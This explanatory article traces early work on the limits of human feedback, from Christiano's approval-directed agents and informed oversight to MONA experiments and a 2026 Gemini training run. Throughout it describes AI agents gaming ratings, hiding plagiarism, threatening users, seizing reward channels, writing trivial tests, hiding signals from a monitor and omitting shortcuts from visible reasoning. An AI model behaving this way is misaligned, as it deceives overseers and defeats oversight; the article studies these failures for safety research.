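# Early statements of the limits of human feedback by Paul Christiano and others

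## Training AI on human judgement, and the first warnings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its work. Companies use it to make chatbots clear, polite and useful, qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. The people giving feedback can reward only what they judge to be good, which may differ from what is good once the work becomes too hard for them to assess. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, examined this problem in blog posts from about 2014 to 2018, before any company had built a widely used product with the method. Colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI and DeepMind restated it in papers.

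### How ratings train an agent

A machine learning system improves by adjusting a large number of internal settings. In supervised learning, the training data include the right answers, such as the label "cat" or "dog" on a photograph, and the system adjusts its settings until its outputs match them. In reinforcement learning, the system, or agent, isn't given the right answers. It produces an answer, a plan or an action and receives a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the settings to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts reinforcement learning among the earliest ideas about how to build AI. Alan Turing sketched it in 1948, and Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated it in a neural network on a digital computer in 1954.

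When a task has many steps, the agent learns to maximise a sum of rewards, usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many researchers think such a sum can express any goal. This view is usually called the reward hypothesis, and Abel and Herrmann (2025) present it in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. Even if it is true, somebody still has to choose the right rewards for each task. This is easy in chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a harder case, a choice between two short poems about a goldfish. Which poem is better has no right answer, unlike who is president of the United States, so developers ask people to choose and treat their preferences as an indirect measure of the reward the developers would have liked to write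 down.

RLHF does this in three steps. First, the agent answers the same request twice, and a person picks the better answer. A second program, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices by ordinary supervised learning. It gives every output a score r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a person prefers x to y is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_x − r_y)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Finally, the agent trains by reinforcement learning with this score as its reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the agent strays far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model predicts preferences poorly for outputs unlike any that people have compared.

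The second step saves labour. In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues showed that a few thousand human comparisons can yield a reward for millions of outputs. But the reward model adds no knowledge that the people making the comparisons lacked, and a perfect one would predict their choices exactly, including their mistakes.

### When better search makes the result worse

The overseer is the person who rates the agent's work, or the system that does so in a person's place. Each output has a true quality, U, which is how good it is by the user's real standards, and a judged quality, B, which is the overseer's rating of it. The user cares about U, but training raises B. Christiano asked what happens to U as agents get better at raising B.

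Suppose a town asks an agent for a plan to cut the running costs of its waterworks, and an engineer rates each plan from 0 to 1. Plan P replaces some old pumps. The engineer understands all of it and judges it correctly, so its true value U and its rating B are both 0.7. Plan Q promises larger savings by changing the chemical treatment, but the change will corrode the pipes within ten years. The engineer can't tell this from the plan, so Q has U = 0.2 and B = 0.9. A weak agent that never finds Q delivers P, which is a decent plan. A stronger agent finds both and delivers Q because it has the higher rating, which leaves the town worse off.

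The effect can be gradual. Suppose the agent can always choose P, but also draws other plans at random. One in a thousand of those is like Q, and the rest are rated lower than P. After n draws, the probability that it has found a plan like Q is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans drawn | Chance of finding Q | Expected B | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

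Someone who watched only the ratings would see steady progress.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers described the same pattern in 2016 in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their example is an agent that learns to play video games with the score as its reward. If a game has a glitch that gives out enormous scores, an agent able to find the glitch will exploit it and stop playing the game in any sense its programmers care about. A less capable agent will keep playing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues later defined the problem formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in for the true reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The engineer's rating is not unhackable, because moving from P to Q raises B by 0.2 and lowers U by 0.5.

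Better search need not end badly. If we add a plan R with U = 0.95 and B = 0.95, an agent strong enough to find all three plans will deliver R. The worry depends on the claim that, as tasks get harder, the highest-rated plans will more and more often be ones the overseer has overrated. This is plausible because a plan can get a high rating either because it is good or because its faults are hidden, and on hard tasks it may be easier to find a plan with hidden faults than a good one. But this is an empirical claim that the arithmetic above does not settle.

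Two other problems can look like this one, and the first is carelessness. Raters get tired, misread and click the wrong button, which scatters their ratings. Averaging over more raters reduces the scatter. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of a hundred independent ones has a standard deviation of only 0.03. More raters would not help with the waterworks engineer, who is not careless. A hundred equally attentive engineers with the same training would still give Q about 0.9, and the gap of 0.7 between B and U would remain.

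The other is an agent that seizes the reward channel, the machinery that records and delivers the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how this could happen. The theory of reinforcement learning places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, so the agent can earn more only through actions that the source then evaluates. For a sufficiently general agent this is false, because the computer that stores the rewards is part of the world in which the agent acts. The agent might have no chance to interfere during training and still work out later that its rewards had always come from that computer. An agent that overwrites the stored number fails at both the literal task and its intent. With Q, the literal task is still done, because the engineer reads the plan and enters 0.9 in good faith, so better computer security would prevent the overwriting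 but would not help with Q.

### Wiener, TAMER and Dewey

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had seen much of this by 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued against the view that a machine can do only what people have put into it and therefore stays under their control. His main example was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

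Wiener thought that people could perhaps understand any machine they built, sooner or later, but that this understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He also thought that an off switch was not enough, because an operator with full power to stop a machine may lack the information he needs to know that he should. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

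Wiener also warned about the goal a machine is given. A machine that learns to fight wars must learn from war games, because there are not enough real wars to learn from. If the rules of the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice national survival. Wiener wrote that when people cannot step in partway, they need to be certain beforehand that the machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

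Human feedback seems to address this second warning, because a person can watch the agent and correct it along the way, so nobody has to state the purpose in advance. But it does not address the first. If the person cannot tell how the work is going, they are in the position of Wiener's patient, and their corrections carry no information about the work.

The researchers who first made such training practical were open about this condition. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a system in which a trainer watches an agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. From the key presses, the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it does not add up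 future rewards, because the trainer is supposed to have considered long-term effects before pressing the key. If Ĥ ranks the actions as the trainer would, the agent behaves exactly as the trainer would most approve, even if Ĥ gets the size of the approval wrong. Christiano's approval-directed agents have much the same form, with the overseer's careful reflection in place of the quick key press.

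Knox and Stone tried the system on two tasks. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. Knox and Stone hid the game's score from the agents' learning process and used it only to measure the results, so the experiment separated something like U from something like B.

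In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best of the earlier methods at that stage cleared 5, and it peaked at 50 after about 120 games. But methods that used the game's score to search directly for a good way of playing cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could teach the agent to play better. In the car task, TAMER agents on average beat a conventional learner over the first five attempts, after which a version of that learner tuned for longer training drew level. Agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that version.

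Human approval got the agents to a decent standard very fast but left them far below what was possible. The ceiling in Tetris may have come from the limits of the trainers' judgement or from the agent's very simple linear model of approval, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Knox and Stone did expect that what the teacher could convey would limit performance. When a trainer runs out of useful advice, the agent merely stops improving, which is a much milder fault than delivering Q.

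They explicitly assumed that the trainer could observe the behaviour and judge its quality, even without being able to perform the task. Given that, they expected TAMER to work however difficult the task was. The assumption is reasonable for falling blocks. They proposed future work on tasks where some of the behaviour is hidden from the trainer or its results come late, and the waterworks has both features.

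Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the general point in his 2014 paper *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, published in the papers of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. His principle is that as reinforcement learning agents become more general and more autonomous, designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes both harder and more important. The waterworks example shows why one might expect both. A more general agent can reach more plans, so there are more chances that one of them earns a high reward for the wrong reason, and the agent can do more damage when it carries out that plan. The principle covers every kind of reward that people design, including scores that a programmer writes by hand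 and human ratings.

### Christiano's starting point

Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, when he began writing about what he called "AI control", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Researchers now use the phrase more narrowly, for ways of containing a system that may be working against its operators. The archive of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists about forty posts and acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

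One of those posts, *Reward engineering*, takes its name from Dewey but uses the term more hopefully. Christiano applied it to a family of techniques that replace an objective which is hard to optimise with a more convenient substitute, itself produced by machine learning. An image generator, for example, can learn by trying to fool a second program that is trained to tell its pictures from real ones. Christiano liked this approach and guessed that it would become more important. Other learning systems could perhaps help to build a better reward when an overseer's judgement is too weak to serve as one.

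He also held that a method that worked on the systems of 2015 was not good enough if it would stop working on more capable ones. Taylor and colleagues credit him with the argument that if the techniques for keeping AI systems in line with their designers' intentions do not scale with the systems' intelligence, a large gap will open between what people can do with AI safely and what they can do with it efficiently. People in a hurry would then have a motive to use AI unsafely.

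## 2014–2015: agents that choose what an overseer would approve

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay hosted on the website Arbital, Christiano proposed an AI system that would choose its actions by predicting what a person would think of them. He suggested that a useful machine might not need a goal of its own. Most people who worried about advanced AI at the time pictured a machine with a goal and asked how to make sure the goal was a good one. Christiano posted the essay on 1 December 2014, but some sources date it to 2018, when he reprinted it in a series of posts on iterated amplification, a training method he had developed in the meantime (Christiano, 2018).

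### Hugh and Arthur

The essay describes Arthur, an AI system that works for a person named Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh is the overseer, but he need not rate anything himself because Arthur predicts his ratings. About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano restated the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), where V(*a*) is the extent to which the operator would, on reflection, consider *a* to be a good action.

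A goal-directed agent would instead predict the outcome of each action and choose the action whose outcome scores best. In chess, it would play the moves most likely to win, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would call good after thinking about them. Hugh will consider who is likely to win, so the two agents will often choose the same move. They choose differently when they foresee a consequence that Hugh would miss, because only the goal-directed agent acts on it.

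Christiano thought this worth accepting because approval-directed agents should fail less severely. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its programmers, since correcting it would keep the agent from reaching that goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do lazy work, and somebody will notice. Arthur also has no reason to protect his present design, so he will search it for flaws if Hugh would approve of that.

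Because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, Christiano concluded that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". The result may be even worse than what Hugh would have managed alone. Suppose that Arthur draws up plans for the waterworks and that Hugh would still rate plan Q at 0.9 after a few hours' thought. Arthur then delivers Q, which has a true quality of 0.2, although Hugh working alone might well have come up with plan P, which has a true quality of 0.7. The minimum accounts for the good plans that Arthur has to forgo, but not for the bad plans that he finds and Hugh overrates.

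### Making Hugh a better judge

Christiano's main answer was that the Hugh in Arthur's prediction can be much more capable than the real one. The real Hugh may have only a minute for a decision, or may be unavailable, but Arthur can predict what he would say after thinking for far longer than he ever could in practice. The hypothetical Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

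Hugh can also judge smaller steps. He may be unable to tell whether a chess program's final move is good, but he could rate its choices about which lines of play to explore next. If Arthur makes billions of such choices each second and the hypothetical Hugh thinks hard about every one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

Finally, Arthur could help by advising Hugh on ratings or by overseeing a more powerful successor. Christiano called this bootstrapping and expected it to happen gradually. As Arthur learns from Hugh's ratings, he becomes a better adviser, and he then trains on the ratings of a better-advised Hugh. The idea grew into amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the AI.

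These devices also have limits. A person who thinks about something for a very long time may end up with different priorities, or convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions, and to make overseers more exotic only in small steps. This is sensible, but it loses some of the advantage of unlimited reflection. For example, if the corrosion in plan Q takes a month of chemistry to discover, Hugh will not find it in a few hours.

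Arthur must also learn what Hugh's approval is. If Arthur had a system that could answer questions in ordinary language, he could ask it how Hugh would rate each action on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano was less comfortable with a version in which Arthur learns from examples: Hugh sometimes enters a rating for a past action, and Arthur picks the action for which he predicts the highest rating. Christiano expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings Hugh enters, because Arthur compares the predicted ratings of his present actions and does not try to raise future ones. But Hugh's later ratings can still depend on what Arthur does now, and Christiano would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

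### The bridge

Even a good judge can give ratings that lead Arthur to a bad decision. Christiano imagined Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. The best action is to cross if the bridge is sound and to wait if it isn't. Arthur doesn't know which is the case, so he compares the expected ratings, which are 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, and chooses to cross.

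| Hugh's way of rating | Action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action scores 1, others 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings follow the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

In the lower half of the table, Hugh treats a delay as a small nuisance and a collapse as a disaster. Waiting now scores 0.995 and crossing scores 0.99, so Arthur waits. With a 1% risk of collapse, Arthur waits whenever the rating for waiting is above 0.99. For him to wait, the penalty for needless caution must therefore be less than a hundredth of the penalty for a collapse.

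Christiano suggested another repair, in which Hugh rewards the action that was best given what Arthur knew. Driving onto a bridge that might collapse would then score badly even if the bridge held. He thought Hugh should probably use both repairs, and noted that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering. In the bridge case, Hugh knows more about the world than Arthur does but still needs to know what Arthur is thinking. Giving Hugh that knowledge is the problem of informed oversight, which became Christiano's main subject in 2016.

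### The party planner and the worst case

*Scalable AI control* contains Christiano's plainest description of the limits of feedback. He considered about the simplest method available, in which the user rewards the agent by pressing a button when it has done a task well. He thought this would be fine for the systems of the day. But a world-class party planner trained this way would have to offer whichever plan looked best to the user, even if another plan would make a better party. The agent might also manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button.

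Christiano cared about this partly because the same agent would use all its skill to plan a party that served its own reward, for instance one that maximised the profit it depended on, while the user would benefit only from the skill they could recognise. He defined the control problem as the gap between how well AI systems can serve people's values and how well they can serve other values. By this measure, the gap widens as party planners improve.

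To find such gaps in advance, Christiano suggested imagining a system that picks the output with the highest reward, and asking whether a method for controlling it would still work. Imitating people does no better on this test than the button. A car trained to imitate human drivers would also copy their delay of hundreds of milliseconds in reacting to brake lights, so it would fall behind cars trained to pursue the goals of driving directly. *A possible stance for AI control research* gives relying on users' feedback after the fact as an example of a solution that works very well now but may run into trouble as AI improves.

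Christiano guessed in *Scalable AI control* that doing nothing special would be enough to avoid failure, because by the time people were good at building AI systems that could do anything, they would be good at building ones that did what they wanted. He compared himself to a safety engineer at a car company, who keeps working even though the next model will surely include all reasonable precautions. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, he thought there was probably good reason for the common hope that useful AI would arrive alongside or before dangerously powerful agents, but he wanted a more compelling answer.

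He looked for one in a scheme in which a reinforcement learner justifies its proposals and people score them. He then listed the scheme's weaknesses in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*. The most obvious was that the learner has an incentive to find the highest-scoring answers, which need not be good ones. It could exploit the raters' biases, credibly threaten to retaliate for a low rating, or seize the reward channel.

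Christiano proposed using other AI systems as guards. One system could inspect a proposal and warn people of a trick before they read it. But the guard might also be manipulative, so it needs a safer guard of its own, and so on down to a system simple enough for people to deal with directly. For this to work, it must be easier to point out an exploit than to carry it out. For example, the warning might take less time to think of or fit into a shorter message. He was optimistic because he had not come across any possible error that failed this condition. Plan Q seems to meet it, because a guard could tell the engineer to check what the new chemicals do to the pipes without working out the chemistry itself. Researchers later built on the same hope in debate, where one AI system points out the flaws in another's answer.

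A guard's warning helps only if people can understand it. Under the heading "Inscrutability", Christiano considered an AI system whose model of the world uses concepts that don't match any human ones. People might still learn to trust such a concept from its track record. If some hidden quantity has predicted pipe failures correctly for years, an engineer can rely on it without knowing what it stands for. This gets much harder when a system mixes prediction with planning so thoroughly that the only useful prediction in its reasoning is that the plan will be excellent.

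He then described "the very worst case", in which the most productive plan and the process that produced it are both incomprehensible. People can learn whether the plan is safe only by carrying it out and watching, and no AI system that works in a more comprehensible way can make it safe. He thought this case unlikely but admitted he had no really compelling argument against it. If it did happen, the guards would fail, because there would be no short warning for them to give.

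### An agent that looks for mistakes

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, criticized the whole approach in 2022. He argued that an agent motivated to find the plan with the highest evaluation is, in effect, searching for plans that fool the evaluator. He gave the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The two behave alike when young, but as they get smarter, the child who cares about her judgement finds more and more ways to win her approval without working.

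Turner objected to agents that are motivated by approval. He did not object to every use of ratings in training, since ratings might produce an agent that cares about the work itself. But Arthur, as Christiano defined him, chooses actions only by predicted approval. Using Hugh's hypothetical judgement does not solve this problem, because Arthur can find flaws in his own model of Hugh.

Part of the problem is statistical. An agent that picks the highest-rated of many plans tends to pick one that the rater has overrated. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose true quality and rating error are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of 10 plans has an average rating of about 2.2, half of it true quality and half error. For the best of 1,000 plans, the average is about 4.6, split the same way. The overrating roughly doubles,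 but so does the true quality, so the user is better off. Turner's argument depends on a different kind of error, in which a plan misleads or overwhelms the evaluator so completely that a top rating is no evidence of its quality. He thought that a search through enough long, detailed plans would find such plans.

He also rejected the common assumption that checking a plan is easier than making one. He argued that it may not be easier if the maker knows how the checker works and designs the plan to get past it, and that making both of them smarter does not obviously help. This conflicts with Christiano's hope that exploits are easier to point out than to carry out, and neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Turner that an agent which cares about the work itself must also choose plans by some internal estimate, and that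 a plan might fool this estimate too.

Christiano had already recognised the basic objection in 2014. He wrote that Hugh, the overseer, might rate some actions highly because he did not understand them, and that an agent trying to maximise his approval might find and take those actions. He proposed making the internal decisions of Arthur, the agent, approval-directed as well. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of looking for ways to fool him. Arthur might be able to find a plan that would fool Hugh but never take the steps that lead to it. This does not cause an infinite regress, because at the lowest level the program just follows its instructions.

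This answers Turner if somebody can build such an agent. The approach relies on Hugh to recognise a bad step when he sees one, but a search for trouble may consist of steps that each look harmless. It also requires control over how the agent thinks. Christiano at first believed that a search which treats agents as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour probably could not produce approval-directed agents. He later changed his mind and thought that such a search probably could, as could gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's neural networks. In the original essay, he wrote that whether an intelligent agent could do without internal goals was probably the most important question to follow up.

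### Approval in place of long-run reward

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a relative of the proposal a decade later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credited Christiano's essay with a similar aim, which they set out to make precise enough for experiments. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of a sum that includes later rewards, a MONA agent maximises only

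r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later. The agent can still do things that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see beforehand why they should.

This removes the incentive for what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward for a later one. In their coding task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model that it was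 a bad programmer.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary learner earned more of the reward measured in training, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither had seen. So B and U diverged under ordinary training, although both agents received the same ratings, because training used the ratings differently. An ordinary learner that writes easy tests collects a higher reward at the next step, which reinforces writing easy tests, whereas under MONA the tests earn only their own rating.

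Another experiment shows how easily the protection can fail. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training led the agent to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decision that a second, fixed model reached from each summary. Christiano had listed hindsight among the things that could make Hugh a better judge, but he had also warned, in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, that exploits become more serious when people judge actions by their outcomes.

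MONA limits an agent's performance. Move 37 of the second game helped the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, though top players first took it for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised the people who would have had to approve it. The agent can still do more than imitate, however. They proved that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if r^A is exactly the value that the expert could obtain by taking over after the action. In January 2025 they did not recommend the method for existing systems, whose failures people could still mostly detect and patch.

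MONA also doesn't help when a single action earns an undeserved rating. The coding agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The same problem affects the waterworks agent, which writes one plan and receives one rating, so MONA would train it to deliver Q.

MONA also needs a source for the overseer's foresight. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the third of the original tasks, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score by pushing in two. Heath confirmed from the released data that the ordinary learner cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. That agent's approval was calculated from a perfect solution. When Heath instead used approval from simple classifiers trained on examples, the best agent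 never cheated but did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating may be due more to weak training than to sound approval.

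## 2016: why a smarter overseer can still misjudge a weaker agent

Christiano's early proposals depend on an overseer who is better at judging than the agent is at acting. He hoped to maintain that advantage by giving the overseer help from earlier AI systems, the idea that became amplification. In two posts from early 2016, he concluded that the advantage isn't enough, because a weaker agent can still know something about its own work that the overseer has missed.

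### What an ideal overseer has to know

*Adequate oversight*, from February 2016, starts with ideal reasoners, who draw every conclusion their information supports. Suppose the overseer rates each output y at its expected true quality, given everything the overseer knows, and the agent picks the output for which it expects the highest rating. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, this agent does as well as one that picks whatever it thinks is best:

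E[B(y) | agent's information] = E[ E[U(y) | overseer's information] | agent's information ] = E[U(y) | agent's information].

The first step only writes out the definition of the rating. The second is a standard rule of probability, which applies because the overseer's information includes the agent's. Intuitively, the agent can't predict which way a better-informed overseer will correct it, because if it expected the overseer to rate a plan higher than it does, it would already have a reason to raise its own estimate.

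Suppose the agent is evaluating plan Q for the waterworks and thinks there is a 50% chance that the new chemicals corrode the pipes. Q is worth 0.2 if they do and 0.9 if they don't, so the agent's estimate is 0.55. An engineer who has tested the chemicals will enter either 0.2 or 0.9. The agent doesn't know which, so it also expects a rating of 0.55, and pursuing the rating leads it to the same choice as pursuing quality. This also requires the ratings to follow the stakes, as in the repaired version of Christiano's bridge example. Now suppose the agent has discovered the corrosion and the engineer hasn't. The agent's estimate falls to 0.2, but it expects the engineer to enter 0.9.

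Real reasoners are usually in the second position, even when the overseer is smarter. An overseer may be more accurate than the agent about plans in general and still be wrong about the plan the agent chooses, because the agent doesn't choose at random. Suppose the engineer would notice 990 of the 1,000 flaws that a plan can have, while the agent knows of only 50. If one of those 50 is among the ten that the engineer misses, and it makes the plan appear to save more than the alternatives, the agent will build its plan around it. Searching for a highly rated plan leads the agent to plans about which it has worked out something that the overseer doesn't know.

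Jessica Taylor of MIRI (writing as jessicat) put the condition more formally in *Informed oversight* in March 2016. The overseer's rating has to be an "efficient" estimate of quality relative to the agent, meaning that the agent cannot predict an error in it. Maximising the rating is then the same as maximising quality from the agent's point of view. An overseer smarter than the agent is not guaranteed to meet this condition, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing y that the overseer never has.

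Her first example is a sudoku with many solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands in only part of the grid, and that part is good if it belongs to some complete solution. The overseer is better at sudoku and can produce solutions, but most of them won't match the agent's part, so it cannot tell whether that part is good. Another example is a picture that may carry a hidden message. An overseer who cannot detect such messages has to give the picture the same rating with or without one.

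### Plagiarism, and a puzzle with a shortcut

Christiano named the problem in *The informed oversight problem*, also from March 2016. He described it as a game between an agent A and a more capable overseer B. A produces an output y, and B sees it and gives the reward B(y). The goal is a high U(y), the output's true quality. The task is to design B so that A gets the most reward by trying its best to achieve that goal, even if A is not good at it.

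Christiano's main example was plagiarism. In a version that Taylor and colleagues used later that year, an AI system has learned to write novels from a large collection of human ones. The system may be much less intelligent than its human overseer, but it can reword an existing novel by a simple scheme so that a text search finds no match. The overseer would see the copying at once by comparing the two books, but doesn't know which book the system copied.

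Christiano also built a toy model in which each player's work can be counted. Both players can query a function O, which returns a fixed but random-looking string for each input. A receives a 10-bit string x and has to find a string y that passes a test depending on x. An honest A tries candidates one by one. Each has about a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of passing, so the search takes about 1,024 queries. A can instead make up an 80-bit string z, append x twice and submit y = O(zxx). This takes one query and passes B's check, although U counts it as cheating.

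To rule out the shortcut, B might have to try all 2⁸⁰ (about 1.2 × 10²⁴) possible values of z. At a billion queries per second, this would take about 38 million years. An overseer a thousand times faster would still need 38,000 years, so a moderate advantage in ability barely helps B. But if B learned the value of z, it could confirm the cheating with one query. The remedy therefore seems to be giving B information about how A did its work.

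This makes plagiarism different from the sudoku. A comment on Taylor's Arbital entry *Informed oversight* points out that the sudoku agent can justify a good answer by showing the full grid, and that rewarding the agent for doing so is easy. A plagiarist could prove its guilt just as briefly, by naming the book or the string z, but an honest author has no short proof of originality. The overseer needs to hear the arguments against an output, but the agent that knows them would lower its own reward by revealing them.

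### Paying the agent to explain itself

The overseer could get the information by looking at the agent's thought process. Taylor noted that this would let the overseer use everything the agent knows, but only if the overseer understands something about how the agent thinks, and she wanted a solution that assumed less. Christiano suggested that the agent submit a report with its output. For a novel, the report could list the works that the story draws on. Taylor and colleagues wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even if revealing a problem such as plagiarism would ruin the work's score, but they did not know what form the report should take. If it only answers questions about the kinds of misconduct the overseer has thought of, it may miss others.

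The agent also needs a reason to write an honest report. Christiano explained why the obvious solution, a bonus for information, fails. The agent's reward would be B + λ·Info, where Info measures how much the report tells the overseer about the work and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the agent can write an original story, which the overseer rates at 0.6, or plagiarise a better one. The overseer rates the plagiarised story at 0.9 if the agent hides the plagiarism and 0.2 if the agent discloses it. The report that discloses plagiarism has Info = 1, and the other two reports have Info = 0.

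| Choice | Reward | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hidden plagiarism | 0.9 | **0.9** | **0.9** | 0.9 |
| Disclosed plagiarism | 0.2 + λ | 0.2 | 0.7 | **1.2** |

The agent never writes an original story, because hidden plagiarism scores 0.3 higher than original work whatever the bonus is. It hides the plagiarism when λ is below 0.7 and confesses when λ is above 0.7. A large bonus does at least let the overseer learn of the plagiarism, but it also rewards the agent for doing things that are worth confessing, and the user still doesn't get an original story.

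William Saunders proposed a way out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, which lets the overseer learn from one report to the next. The overseer rates each work before reading its report, but uses all earlier reports to do so, and gives the bonus only for new information. With λ = 0.5, an agent that plagiarises and confesses for the first time earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, more than it could get by hiding the copying. The second time, the overseer recognises the trick, rates the work at 0.2, and gives no bonus because the report contains nothing new. Original work, at 0.6, now earns more. The agent has no reason to withhold its first confession to protect later rewards, because each work is a separate episode and the agent cares only about the reward in the current one.

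This works if what the overseer learns from one confession carries over to the next case. Learning that the agent rewords old novels may well carry over, since the overseer can start to look for rewording. In Christiano's toy model, a confession wouldn't help with later cases, at least if the overseer sees only the strings, because the agent can make up a fresh z each time and the old ones don't help the overseer find it. Saunders acknowledged that his scheme fails for deceptions that nobody can explain in a general way. He also expected training to be much harder, because the agent earns the bonus for each kind of explanation only once. An agent may also be able to carry out a trick for some time before it can explain it clearly enough for the overseer to understand, and until then nobody could tell that anything was wrong.

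### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google gives some evidence of how pressure affects what an AI system discloses. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for taking shortcuts that also applied to this written reasoning by accident. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

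Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. If the number of actual shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

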